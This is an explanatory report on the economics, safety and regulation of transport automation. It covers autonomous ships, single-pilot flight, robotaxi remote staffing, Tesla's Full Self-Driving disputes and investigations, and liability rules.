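Kooij and Hekkenberg (2021) point out in *Identification of a task based implementation path for unmanned autonomous ships* that sailors do much more than navigate. Ship designers assume that engineers will be aboard to keep the engines running. Sailors also check and refasten the cargo during the voyage, and several of them moor the ship in port. They keep a lookout, put out fires, restart machinery after a fault and decide what to do when something unexpected happens. An owner who removes the crew has to find another way to do each of these tasks or accept the risk of leaving it undone.

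People also cause accidents. Gezer and colleagues cite European figures in which 54.2% of the marine casualties and incidents investigated between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. The figure leaves out the accidents that sailors prevented, and the people who take over from them ashore will make mistakes too, so removing the crew wouldn't necessarily halve the number of accidents.

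*Unmanned ships are coming* (Matthews, 2017) describes a more careful attempt, in which researchers took 100 accidents from 1999 to 2015 and asked how each might have gone with nobody aboard. They found that collisions and groundings would have been much less likely. But the accidents that still happened could have been worse, especially fires, because no one would have been aboard to fight them.

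### A bulk carrier with nobody aboard

The European research project MUNIN designed an autonomous bulk carrier and worked out what it would cost to run. *Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015) compared it with a conventional ship 230 metres long, whose crew grows from 19 to 22 as the ship ages. The comparison covered each ship's costs over 25 years, with future costs discounted by 8% a year. The conventional ship's costs came to $158.4 million, of which fuel and port calls made up 62%.

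The autonomous ship crosses the ocean with no one aboard, and a crew boards it to enter and leave port. Its costs differ from those of the conventional ship as follows.

| Change | Gain or loss over 25 years |
|---|---|
| No crew wages, travel or supplies | +$10.5 million |
| Shore control centre and maintenance crews in port | −$2.8 million |
| More expensive ship, with autonomy and backup machinery | −$3.4 million |
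| Boarding crews for port calls | −$3.2 million |
| Better fuel efficiency | +$5.9 million |
| **Net** | **+$7.0 million** |

The shore control centre has 169 employees for 90 ships, and each operator monitors six of them. Covering one position around the clock takes 5.7 people, yet the staff cost only $116,000 per ship per year, compared with about $945,000 for the crew they replace. A nine-person team repairs the ship in port for another $135,000 a year. The fuel savings come from leaving out the deckhouse and living quarters, which makes the ship lighter and reduces wind resistance and electricity use.

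A gain of $7 million is about 4% of the conventional ship's lifetime cost. It depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Net result over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Main case: the autonomous ship costs 10% more to build, and both burn heavy fuel oil | +$7.0 million |
| The autonomous ship costs 20% more to build | +$3.6 million |
| Fuel efficiency does not improve | +$1.1 million |
| The autonomous ship burns marine diesel, and the conventional ship burns heavy fuel oil | −$29.7 million |
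| Both ships burn marine diesel | +$8.5 million |

The fourth row is the most important, because MUNIN's engineers had concluded that the autonomous ship should run on diesel. Heavy fuel oil is so thick that it has to be heated and purified on board, which is hard to do without engineers. The project forecast that diesel would cost 64% more. The main case still assumes heavy fuel oil, against the designers' advice, although treating the oil on land might solve the problem. Matthews reports that in the version published in 2017, autonomy made freight 3.4% cheaper with the better fuel efficiency, but up to 14.8% more expensive with the cleaner fuel. A worldwide limit on sulphur has since pushed many conventional ships towards more expensive fuel, which partly weakens this objection.

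The savings on wages alone barely pay for the autonomous ship. Without the fuel savings, the gain is $1.1 million, less than a third of the extra $3.4 million it costs to build. An owner who left out the backup machinery would save that $3.4 million, but that machinery replaces the engineers when something breaks at sea.

Adding staff to the control centre would be relatively cheap. Having one operator for every two ships instead of every six would add at most about $1.5 million per ship over 25 years, according to a rough calculation from the project's wage figures. The owner in the main case could easily afford that, but the owner without the fuel savings would lose money.

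Kretschmann and colleagues deliberately left the financial effects of safety out of the comparison, so it excludes both the accidents autonomy might prevent and those it might make worse. *Costs and Benefits of Autonomous Shipping* (2021), a research review, adds that the later version omits the cost of getting a crew to the ship in an emergency. The review also found that insurance costs were very uncertain and that estimates of the extra communication costs ranged from 10% to ten times a conventional ship's. Because the margin is 4%, any of these could change the result.

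### The last two people aboard

Wages matter more on small ships with well-paid crews. In *A task-based analysis of the economic viability of low-manned and unmanned cargo*, Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg (2021) studied the effect of removing the crew in steps from a 135-metre container ship that sails between Belfast and Antwerp with a crew of 11. The crew costs €1.17 million a year, about 17% of the costs they counted.

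| Tasks automated or moved ashore | Crew still needed | Crew cost saved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation in open water | 9 | 6% |
| Mooring, deck maintenance, port watch, paperwork and cargo checks | 3 | 48% |
| Navigation near the coast and refuelling | 2 | 67% |
| Engine maintenance and remaining duties | 0 | 100% |

Automating navigation in open water saves only as much as two deck boys earn. The big savings come from automating other work. The last step in automation saves €391,200 a year, which is what the chief engineer and second engineer cost. That is a third of the crew bill, so the owner has a strong reason to remove the two people who can repair the engine.

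The first three steps paid for themselves even under pessimistic assumptions, though a further 2% rise in costs would have wiped out the gain from the second step. Removing the whole crew saved money if the ship ran on diesel generators, but not if it used hydrogen fuel cells. None of the steps would save money on a ship with an Algerian crew, which costs less than a fifth as much as the Dutch company's crew. Companies that already save on wages by hiring cheaper crews therefore have little reason to replace those crews with machines.

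An expected shortage of officers is another reason to want fewer people at sea. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. An owner who can't find a navigator may want automation even if it costs more.

### How long the crew stayed on Yara Birkeland

Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles along the Norwegian coast. Its owner planned to run it with a crew from 2018 and autonomously by 2020, according to Maritime Business World's *Yara Birkeland project paused due to coronavirus* (2020). The owner later moved the date for autonomy to 2022. The ship began commercial service in spring 2022 with a crew aboard. Kongsberg, which supplies its technology, says the crew has fallen from five to three and that a further cut to two is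 planned.

In March 2023 the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision. A two-year trial was due to end in 2024, but Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the ship, later expected the trial to be nearly complete only in early 2026. Yara blamed the delay on the time needed to make the technology robust and the lack of regulations for such ships.

The crew's jobs are moving ashore one at a time. The control centre won approval to do the chief engineer's job for one ship in July 2025 and for two in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The other two ships are the electric vessels Marit and Therese. In June 2026 SINTEF said the next goal was to move the navigator ashore, followed by the captain. Yara Birkeland still had people on the bridge more than four years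 after it entered service.

The trial showed that one person ashore can look after the machinery of three ships while people aboard handle the navigation. It did not test whether that person could manage three ships with no crew aboard. Kenneth Vestly, who worked the first shift covering three ships, said of the tools that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work".

The delay also suggests that neither the company nor the regulator was willing to remove the crew just to meet a date. Yara had reasons other than wages to be patient. It says the ship saves money on every container it carries, and that the publicity makes up for a very long payback period. Because Yara values that publicity, it has a lot to lose from an accident. Kooij and colleagues put the project's cost at about €30 million, roughly five times that of a conventional ship of the same size, though batteries accounted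 for much of the difference.

Uncrewed ships have made more progress in work other than carrying freight. Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, reports that two Reach Remote vessels now sail without anyone aboard, one in the North Sea and one in Australian waters. Reach had to convince the authorities that it had at least as much control as on a crewed ship. These survey vessels are much smaller than the ships they replace, so they save fuel as well as wages. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, also sees small craft like these as the immediate market and crewless ocean-going cargo ships as a longer-term prospect.

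### One person on the bridge

On many conventional ships, an autopilot already holds the course while a single officer on watch has to notice when the course is wrong. Two accidents on such ships in 2025 show how this arrangement can fail.

On 22 May the container ship NCL Salten ran aground near Trondheim at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. Nobody was hurt. gCaptain's *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* reports that the second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch. Police told the news agency NTB that he should have changed course on entering the fjord, CBS News reported. Bridges have an alarm that goes off if the officer shows no sign of being awake, but Norwegian inspectors confirmed that the ship's alarm was switched off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before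 Boxship Grounded* (2025).

Two months earlier, on 10 March, the container ship Solong had hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the coast of Yorkshire. One man was missing and presumed dead, The Independent reported. Solong had kept almost the same course for more than eight hours, according to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*. Its master had taken over the watch alone at 7 a.m. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, though visibility varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. Radar can give much more warning than that if someone is watching it, but by sight alone, at Solong's speed of 16 knots, the master would have had between one and seven and a half minutes to act.

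The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* notes that the rules require a lookout at night and in fog, and that the MAIB had criticised the lack of one after earlier collisions. The tanker's operator, Crowley, replied that watch requirements differ for ships at anchor.

Saving wages is a possible reason for leaving only one person on the bridge, but investigators have not established it in either case. On the ship that Kooij and colleagues studied, another able seaman and a replacement for his time off would cost €48,000 a year, or 0.7% of the ship's costs. NCL Salten had 16 people aboard, so it is not clear that it lacked someone else to stand watch, though the others may have been resting or needed elsewhere. Norwegian police were examining whether the ship had followed the rules on bridge staffing and hours of rest. In another grounding,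 the Norwegian Maritime Authority found problems with both. Its rules normally require two people on the bridge, but allow an officer to be the only lookout in daylight after a thorough risk assessment.

The MAIB thinks the problem is wider than a few careless officers. In its July 2025 annual report, it wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use the alerts that would warn them, according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. Pinsent Masons (2025) noted in its summary that collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of declining. Uber had created a similar monitoring job when it left a single operator in each test car.

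Software doesn't fall asleep, which is a fair argument for autonomous ships. A system that detected the fjord or the anchored tanker and turned the ship away would have prevented either accident. But an autopilot that only holds a course makes the officer's job duller and no less important, and owners can buy one long before a system that avoids hazards is ready.

### One pilot during cruise

As autopilots improved, airlines went from three fully trained pilots to two on some routes, according to Benson and colleagues. A newer proposal would leave one pilot at the controls while a long flight is cruising and the other pilot rests. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns sleeping, but under the proposal two might be enough.

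Suppose a third pilot costs $200 an hour on a 12-hour flight, so flying without one saves $2,400. If a crash does $2 billion of harm, the saving exceeds the expected added harm unless removing the pilot causes more than one extra crash in about 830,000 flights. Fatal airliner accidents happen only about once in several million flights, so an airline that weighed only wages against harm could accept several times today's risk, even if it had to pay for all the harm.

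The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a stricter test, asking whether the arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. In 2025 it reported that a study led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre had concluded that this could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. The pilot at the controls might fall ill, fall asleep or need the toilet, and nobody would be checking that pilot's actions while the other rested. The resting pilot might be groggy when woken in an emergency. EASA decided to look first at how new cockpit technology could make flights with two pilots safer.

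Airbus and Dassault were the manufacturers most interested in the idea. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with the airline Cathay Pacific on a version for the A350, and Airbus argued that new technology had been making aircraft safer for decades. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States, oppose the plan. They argue that a second pilot catches mistakes and shares the work in an emergency, and that the real aim is to cut costs. EASA's study supports their main safety arguments, although the unions also have jobs to protect.

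### Remote staff for robotaxis

A robotaxi company saves the driver's wages but pays remote workers to help in situations the car's software can't resolve. If a remote worker costs $30 an hour and looks after 40 cars, that comes to 75 cents per car per hour, much less than a driver's wages. Doubling the number of cars per worker to 80 would save only another 37.5 cents per car per hour.

A fleet needs more workers than its average number of requests would keep busy. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for an average of one hour between requests for help, and each request takes a worker one minute. On average, about 16 workers are busy. With 25 on duty, fewer than one request in 20 has to wait, usually for only a few seconds.

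Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights in one part of the city. The 300 cars there now request help after every five minutes of driving, because they have trouble with the dark junctions. Answering every request promptly would keep more than 60 workers busy. With fewer workers, the queue grows until so many cars are standing still that they send no new requests.

| Situation | Workers on duty | Cars per worker | Typical wait for help |
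|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 25 | 40 | None |
| Power cut | 25 | 40 | 13 minutes |
| Power cut | 50 | 20 | Nearly 2 minutes |
| Power cut | 70 | 14 | A few seconds |

Cars in the affected area would spend about two-thirds of their time waiting, many of them blocking junctions that buses and ambulances need. At $30 an hour, keeping 45 extra workers on duty all year would cost nearly $12 million. The company would pay all of that, while much of the harm from having too few workers would fall on other road users. An operator watching six ships could face the same problem if a storm hit them all at once.

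Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where a large power cut had knocked out the traffic lights. Waymo said its cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a person to confirm, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. More workers would have helped, as would software that needed confirmation less often.

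In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though the fleet has since grown. These workers advise the cars but don't drive them. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one worker for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. The ratios are hard to compare because a company can have more cars per worker either by having better software or by letting cars wait longer for help.

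A regulator judging whether a fleet has enough staff would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait at the worst times, and what they do while waiting. A company could test its staffing without blocking any streets by simulating a power cut and sending the resulting requests to its real staff. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That is cheaper than keeping dozens of people on standby, but it means the cars handle situations that Waymo had previously wanted a person to check.

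## Selling automation to drivers who stay responsible

A robotaxi company has to pay people to help its cars when they run into trouble, but a carmaker that sells driver assistance gets supervision free because the customer who buys the system also watches over it on every trip. The customer is also usually held responsible if the system's mistake causes a crash.

Suppose a software fault will cause 20 crashes over the life of a fleet, each doing $1 million of harm, and the developer can remove it for $6 million. Suppose also that a robotaxi company bears 90% of the harm, the other two businesses in the table bear 20%, and the supplier hears about only five of the crashes.

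| Business | Who earns the money | Who sees the failures | Who answers first for a crash | Saving the developer expects from the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a robotaxi service | Operator, from fares | Operator | Operator | $18 million |
| Selling driver assistance to car owners | Carmaker, from sales or subscriptions | Driver, and the carmaker if cars send back data | Driver | $4 million |
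| Supplying software to a carmaker or shipbuilder | Supplier, from a fee or a price per unit | Carmaker or shipowner, unless the contract shares the data | Driver or shipowner | $1 million |

Leaving reputation aside, only the robotaxi company gains by fixing the fault. Making the supplier pay for all the harm would not be enough to persuade it to fix the fault, because without the operating data it would still expect to save only $5 million.

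A supplier can charge a carmaker far more than a repair costs if the carmaker is locked into buying from it. Suppose fixing a fault would prevent $20 million of harm and cost the supplier $6 million. If the carmaker bears all the harm and changing suppliers would cost $30 million, the supplier can charge almost $20 million for the fix. If the carmaker bears only 20% of the harm, the fix is worth $4 million to it, so it would not pay even the $6 million and the fault stays. Buyers can protect themselves by agreeing on repair prices and data sharing before they sign a contract.

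Suppliers have reputations to protect. Mobileye made the chip that interpreted camera images for Tesla's first version of Autopilot. The two companies parted after a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, and Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla replied that Mobileye had objected to Tesla's plan to develop its own vision software, and each company had a commercial reason to prefer its own account.

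Tesla now runs two of these businesses. It sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) to motorists who must supervise it. On 3 September 2026 it also began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that the robotaxis' software would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027 and would not need supervision (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

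Ending supervision could cost Tesla money even if the software stayed the same. Suppose a customer drives 8,000 miles a year with FSD and has a major collision once every 5.3 million miles, the rate Tesla reports. If each collision costs $200,000, taking responsibility would cost Tesla about $300 per customer per year. That is about a quarter of a year's subscription at $99 a month, the US price at the start of 2026. The true cost could be higher because Tesla's reported rate leaves out crashes that drivers prevented by taking over, some of which would happen without supervision.

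### Paid before the product worked

For years Tesla sold FSD partly on the promise of what the car would do later. One customer paid $8,000 in 2017 for lifetime access, according to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the disputes. That customer is a plaintiff in a class action on behalf of people who bought FSD between October 2016 and August 2024.

The promise depended on the car's computer. Tesla fitted one called HW3 to about 4 million cars from roughly 2019 to 2023. Elon Musk conceded in April 2026 that HW3 could not support unsupervised driving, and on 3 December he told shareholders that it had a hardware flaw, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). HW3's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which its processors can fetch data, is about an eighth of its successor AI4's, rather than the third that Tesla had intended. Musk blamed a component design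 that Tesla had licensed from another company.

Bandwidth limits how large a neural network the car can run. IT之家 estimates that HW3's actual bandwidth is about 28 gigabytes a second, compared with the 68 Tesla announced. If the software analyses the scene 20 times a second and fetches the whole network each time, the network can be no larger than 1.4 gigabytes. On AI4, the limit would be 11.2 gigabytes.

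Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the flaw, so it is unclear whether the company kept selling FSD for these cars after it knew. Tesla had previously said HW3 was limited because self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected.

In April Tesla announced a retrofit for HW3 owners, but Schock's *Tesla HW3* (2026) reports that the company has effectively dropped the plan. Owners will instead get a reduced version of FSD that still needs supervision, and either a discount or the right to transfer their FSD package. In Austria, two law firms plan to sue on behalf of buyers who paid several thousand euros, according to APA's *Österreichische Anwälte wollen Tesla klagen* (2026).

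If each upgrade cost $2,000, a figure invented for illustration, upgrading 500,000 cars would cost $1 billion, whereas a discount on a new car brings in another sale. This is mainly a consumer dispute, but it also affects safety incentives. A company that owes its customers an upgrade has a reason to avoid concluding that their hardware is inadequate, much as the Southwest contract gave Boeing a reason to avoid finding that pilots needed a simulator. No public evidence shows that this influenced the software Tesla sends to HW3 cars.

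In early 2026 Tesla moved from selling FSD outright to monthly subscriptions. A subscriber who loses confidence can cancel, which gives Tesla more reason to keep the product good after the sale. But customers may never notice that the system missed a hazard, even though they notice every day how smooth the ride is.

Musk's pay depends partly on the number of FSD subscribers. The award that shareholders approved in November 2025 could give him Tesla shares worth about $1 trillion in 12 instalments. He earns each instalment only if Tesla reaches a target for its market value and another for its products or profits. The product targets include 10 million active FSD subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla had 1.48 million paying FSD users in mid-2026, according to 力基咨询, so the subscription target is nearly seven times that number.

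None of the 12 product and profit targets in Musk's pay award measures safety. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, such a large reward for easily measured results could draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. The award discourages recklessness indirectly, since a scandal could lower Tesla's market value and Tesla would pay for many of its robotaxis' crashes. Musk already had a great deal at stake, since he has said that autonomy will decide whether Tesla is worth a lot of money or "basically zero", Transport Topics reported. No public evidence connects the pay targets to a particular engineering decision.

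### What the names promise

California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2023 of advertising driver assistance as if the cars could drive themselves. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

An administrative law judge sided with the DMV after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge thought a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without the driver's constant attention. aggregoctt's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading* quotes the judge as calling that belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter". The judge considered "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, but still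 misleading.

Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). At the hearing stage, its lawyers said the DMV had never shown that any Californian was misled, and that customers see clear and repeated disclaimers (iTiger's *Tesla Motors Challenges California DMV Over False Advertising Ruling on Autopilot Claims*). The judge held that the DMV did not have to prove actual harm.

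The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but decided not to suspend the manufacturing licence, and it gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name Autopilot. By 17 February 2026 Tesla had dropped the word from its marketing in California, and it had already started calling its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla therefore avoided the suspension. Tesla still sued that month to overturn the ruling, which it says unfairly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

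The names of driver-assistance systems seem to affect what drivers think is safe. In a survey published in 2019, IIHS gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five systems but no other information. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some of the drivers had probably heard of Tesla's system, so their answers may partly reflect its reputation rather than its name.

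In an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, researchers introduced 90 people to the same driving system, using the invented name "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. The AutonoDrive group were more likely to overestimate what the system could do. But their briefing had stressed its abilities, while the other group's had stressed its limits, so the name may not have caused the difference.

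Neither study shows that a name alone makes drivers look away for longer. A carmaker could test this by displaying different names in otherwise identical cars and tracking drivers' eyes.

### Keeping drivers' attention

A reminder to watch the road is unnecessary when the driver is already watching, and it irritates a paying customer. In late 2022 a Tesla owner suggested that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD should no longer get reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, which led NHTSA to ask questions, according to *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023). In December 2025 Musk said that a new version of FSD would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting while driving.

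Studies indicate that drivers need more reminders as they gain experience, although the suggestion assumes they need fewer. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten people a Volvo with lane centring for a month. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

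A later study by the same institutions followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings. As they learned how the system worked, they responded quickly enough to stop the warnings from escalating, then went back to whatever had distracted them. Both studies were small, but they compared the same drivers over time, so differences between cautious and careless people cannot explain the change.

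Inattention also appears in crash records. NHTSA classified 467 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak given how freely they could use the system. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update had worked.

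Tesla is not unusual in having weak safeguards. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems from several carmakers and found 11 poor. Only one, from Lexus, was acceptable. When most competitors have weak monitoring, a carmaker whose system nags drivers more may lose customers.

In *The cost of AI-driven accidents*, Zarra applies the term "moral crumple zone" to drivers in this position, who take the blame for a machine they had little control over. The term fits a driver who chose to watch a film less well than it fits the drivers in the nine FSD crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA discussed in its July 2026 letter. NHTSA wrote that those drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

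### Federal investigations of Tesla

Besides the visibility case, NHTSA has opened an investigation of cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while Full Self-Driving was engaged (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Reuters, 2025). The agency is also examining Tesla's crash reporting (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*) and a petition about the robotaxis (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

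| Subject | Vehicles | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation; about 80 reports by mid-2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Completeness of crash reports | Not applicable | Under investigation |
| Cybercab's compliance with vehicle standards | About 1,000 | Audit opened in September 2026 |
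| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | NHTSA deciding in October 2026 whether to investigate |

Some cars in the red-light cases stopped completely and then drove into the junction, according to 力基咨询. Few drivers would expect this from a car that had just obeyed the light, so even an attentive driver might react too late. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, and Tesla changed its software to address the problem there. The driver is still legally responsible when the car runs a red light.

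Tesla usually argues that drivers caused the crashes by failing to supervise the system, though some juries have ordered it to pay damages. It has also objected to the burden of the inquiries. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time on the traffic-law case because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and was answering three large requests at once, according to an NHTSA document (2026).

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the system was even on. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a resident, the driver told deputies that he had been using automated driving assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). A driver facing charges and the carmaker, which holds the data, each have a reason to blame the other.

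In another case, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was engaged, but that the company redacted part of the record. This does not prove that the system caused the crash. The redacted details might show whether the system or the driver steered across the median.

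### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Tesla compares its figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with a worse average for human drivers. The comparison is misleading if people use FSD mostly where driving is easy. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million on other roads, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of miles with FSD and 40% of miles without it are on freeways, cars crash 1.2 times per million miles with FSD and 2.2 times without it. FSD then appears 45% safer, even though it has no effect on the crash rate on either type of road.

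Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, reanalyzed earlier Tesla data in which cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with only basic safety features. After he adjusted for the greater share of freeway driving among cars using Autopilot, the difference fell to 10%.

In 2024, insurance researchers at IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on studies comparing Nissan and BMW models with and without the equipment. They found no convincing evidence that combining lane centring with automatic speed control prevented crashes. Owners may use these features for only a small part of their driving, so a modest benefit or harm would be hard to detect.

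The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much better. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 for the same models with and without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front half as often. Emergency braking activates only when a driver makes a mistake, so it gives people little reason to stop paying attention. People pay for lane centring because it takes over part of the driving, which also makes their attention drift.

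A carmaker that sells emergency braking and driving automation as one package can credit the whole package with crashes that the braking prevented. To show how Full Self-Driving (FSD) itself affects safety, Tesla could publish crash rates by type of road for cars with the same emergency braking, with FSD on and off, and count the crashes that happen shortly after a driver takes over.

### Giving it away in China

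力基咨询 reports that Tesla charges 64,000 yuan in China for its top driver-assistance package, although ordinary owners still could not use its most advanced functions in September 2026. Local competitors charge much less. On 10 February 2025 BYD, the country's largest carmaker, announced that it would include its "God's Eye" driver assistance in 21 models at no extra charge. The cheapest of these cars cost 69,800 yuan, only slightly more than Tesla's software. Several other Chinese carmakers soon announced plans to put similar systems in cheap cars.

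A carmaker that gives driving automation away can recover its cost only by selling more cars, so it has the most reason to spend on what buyers notice. A better camera for monitoring the driver might cost 500 yuan. Across 4 million cars, roughly BYD's yearly sales, that would add up to 2 billion yuan for a part that customers may find annoying. But low prices can also improve safety by putting emergency braking in more cars.

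On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three students died. Roadworks had closed part of the road. According to data Xiaomi released, driver assistance was controlling the car at 116 km/h. About eight minutes earlier, it had warned the driver to hold the wheel. It warned of an obstacle between two and four seconds before the impact. The driver took over about a second later, and the car was still doing about 97 km/h shortly before it hit the barrier.

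A car travelling at 116 km/h needs about 65 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road, plus another 48 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. For a typical driver to stop in time, the warning had to come when the car was at least 3.5 seconds from the barrier at that speed. The car that crashed was the cheapest version of the SU7, which had no lidar, but nothing published shows that lidar would have prevented the crash or that price competition affected the timing of the warning.

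On 16 April China's industry ministry met representatives of about 60 carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. It also told them not to test or improve these systems on customers' cars through remote updates without approval.

Requiring approval for repairs discourages companies from selling first and fixing later. In the earlier example, a company that could repair each defect remotely for $100,000 launched after 7 weeks of testing with 100 defects, which did $20 million of harm to bystanders. Suppose approval adds $900,000 to the cost of each repair and extends the repair time from 4 weeks to 12. The company then tests for 30 weeks and launches with 10 defects, and the harm to bystanders falls to $6 million, even though each defect stays on the road three times as long. But the total cost, including delay and repairs, rises from $37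 million to $46 million. A regulator could keep more of the benefit at less cost by approving urgent safety fixes quickly and new features slowly.

In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, proposed to start in 2027. It would require cars to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. If every carmaker has to monitor drivers equally strictly, none loses customers to a rival with more lenient reminders.

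## Liability, insurance and the price of an accident

A rule that binds every carmaker protects a careful one from losing customers. Courts can also encourage safety by making a carmaker pay for the crashes that better driver monitoring would have prevented. Liability law largely determines how much of the harm from an accident a company bears. In the basic model of safety spending, a company that bears all of the $500 million harm from an accident spends $23 million on safety, and one that bears 30% of it spends $11 million.

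### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than the law requires, whereas under strict liability it pays no matter how careful it was.

If courts worked perfectly, the company in the example would spend $23 million under either rule. Under strict liability, it would do so because it pays for every accident. Under negligence, a court would set $23 million as the required level of care, and the company would meet it to avoid all liability.

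Strict liability can keep a service off the market that negligence would allow. After the company spends $23 million, a 2% risk remains, which amounts to $10 million of expected harm. A strictly liable company bears that harm too, so its total cost is $33 million and it would not launch a service worth $30 million. Under negligence the victims bear the $10 million, so the company would launch the service even though it costs society $3 million more than it is worth.

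Real courts miss some cases. Suppose the company pays only some of the time when the law says it should.

| Chance that the company pays when it should | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23 million | $23 million |
| 50% | $16 million | $23 million |
| 30% | $11 million | $11 million |

Negligence works better at 50% because meeting the standard removes all liability at once. Complying would cost the company $23 million, while the cheapest way to fall short would cost $26 million in safety spending and expected damages. At 30%, falling short would cost only $21 million, which is less than complying.

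However, victims are less likely to win under negligence, because they have to prove carelessness as well as harm. The court also has to know what a careful company would have done. If it uses common industry practice as the standard, and that practice costs $11 million, the company can avoid liability without spending more.

Zarra expects fully autonomous cars to face strict liability but finds the choice of liability rule harder for cars that still need a human, because the driver's care also matters. A driver who never had to pay for a crash would have less reason to watch the road, although they would still fear injury.

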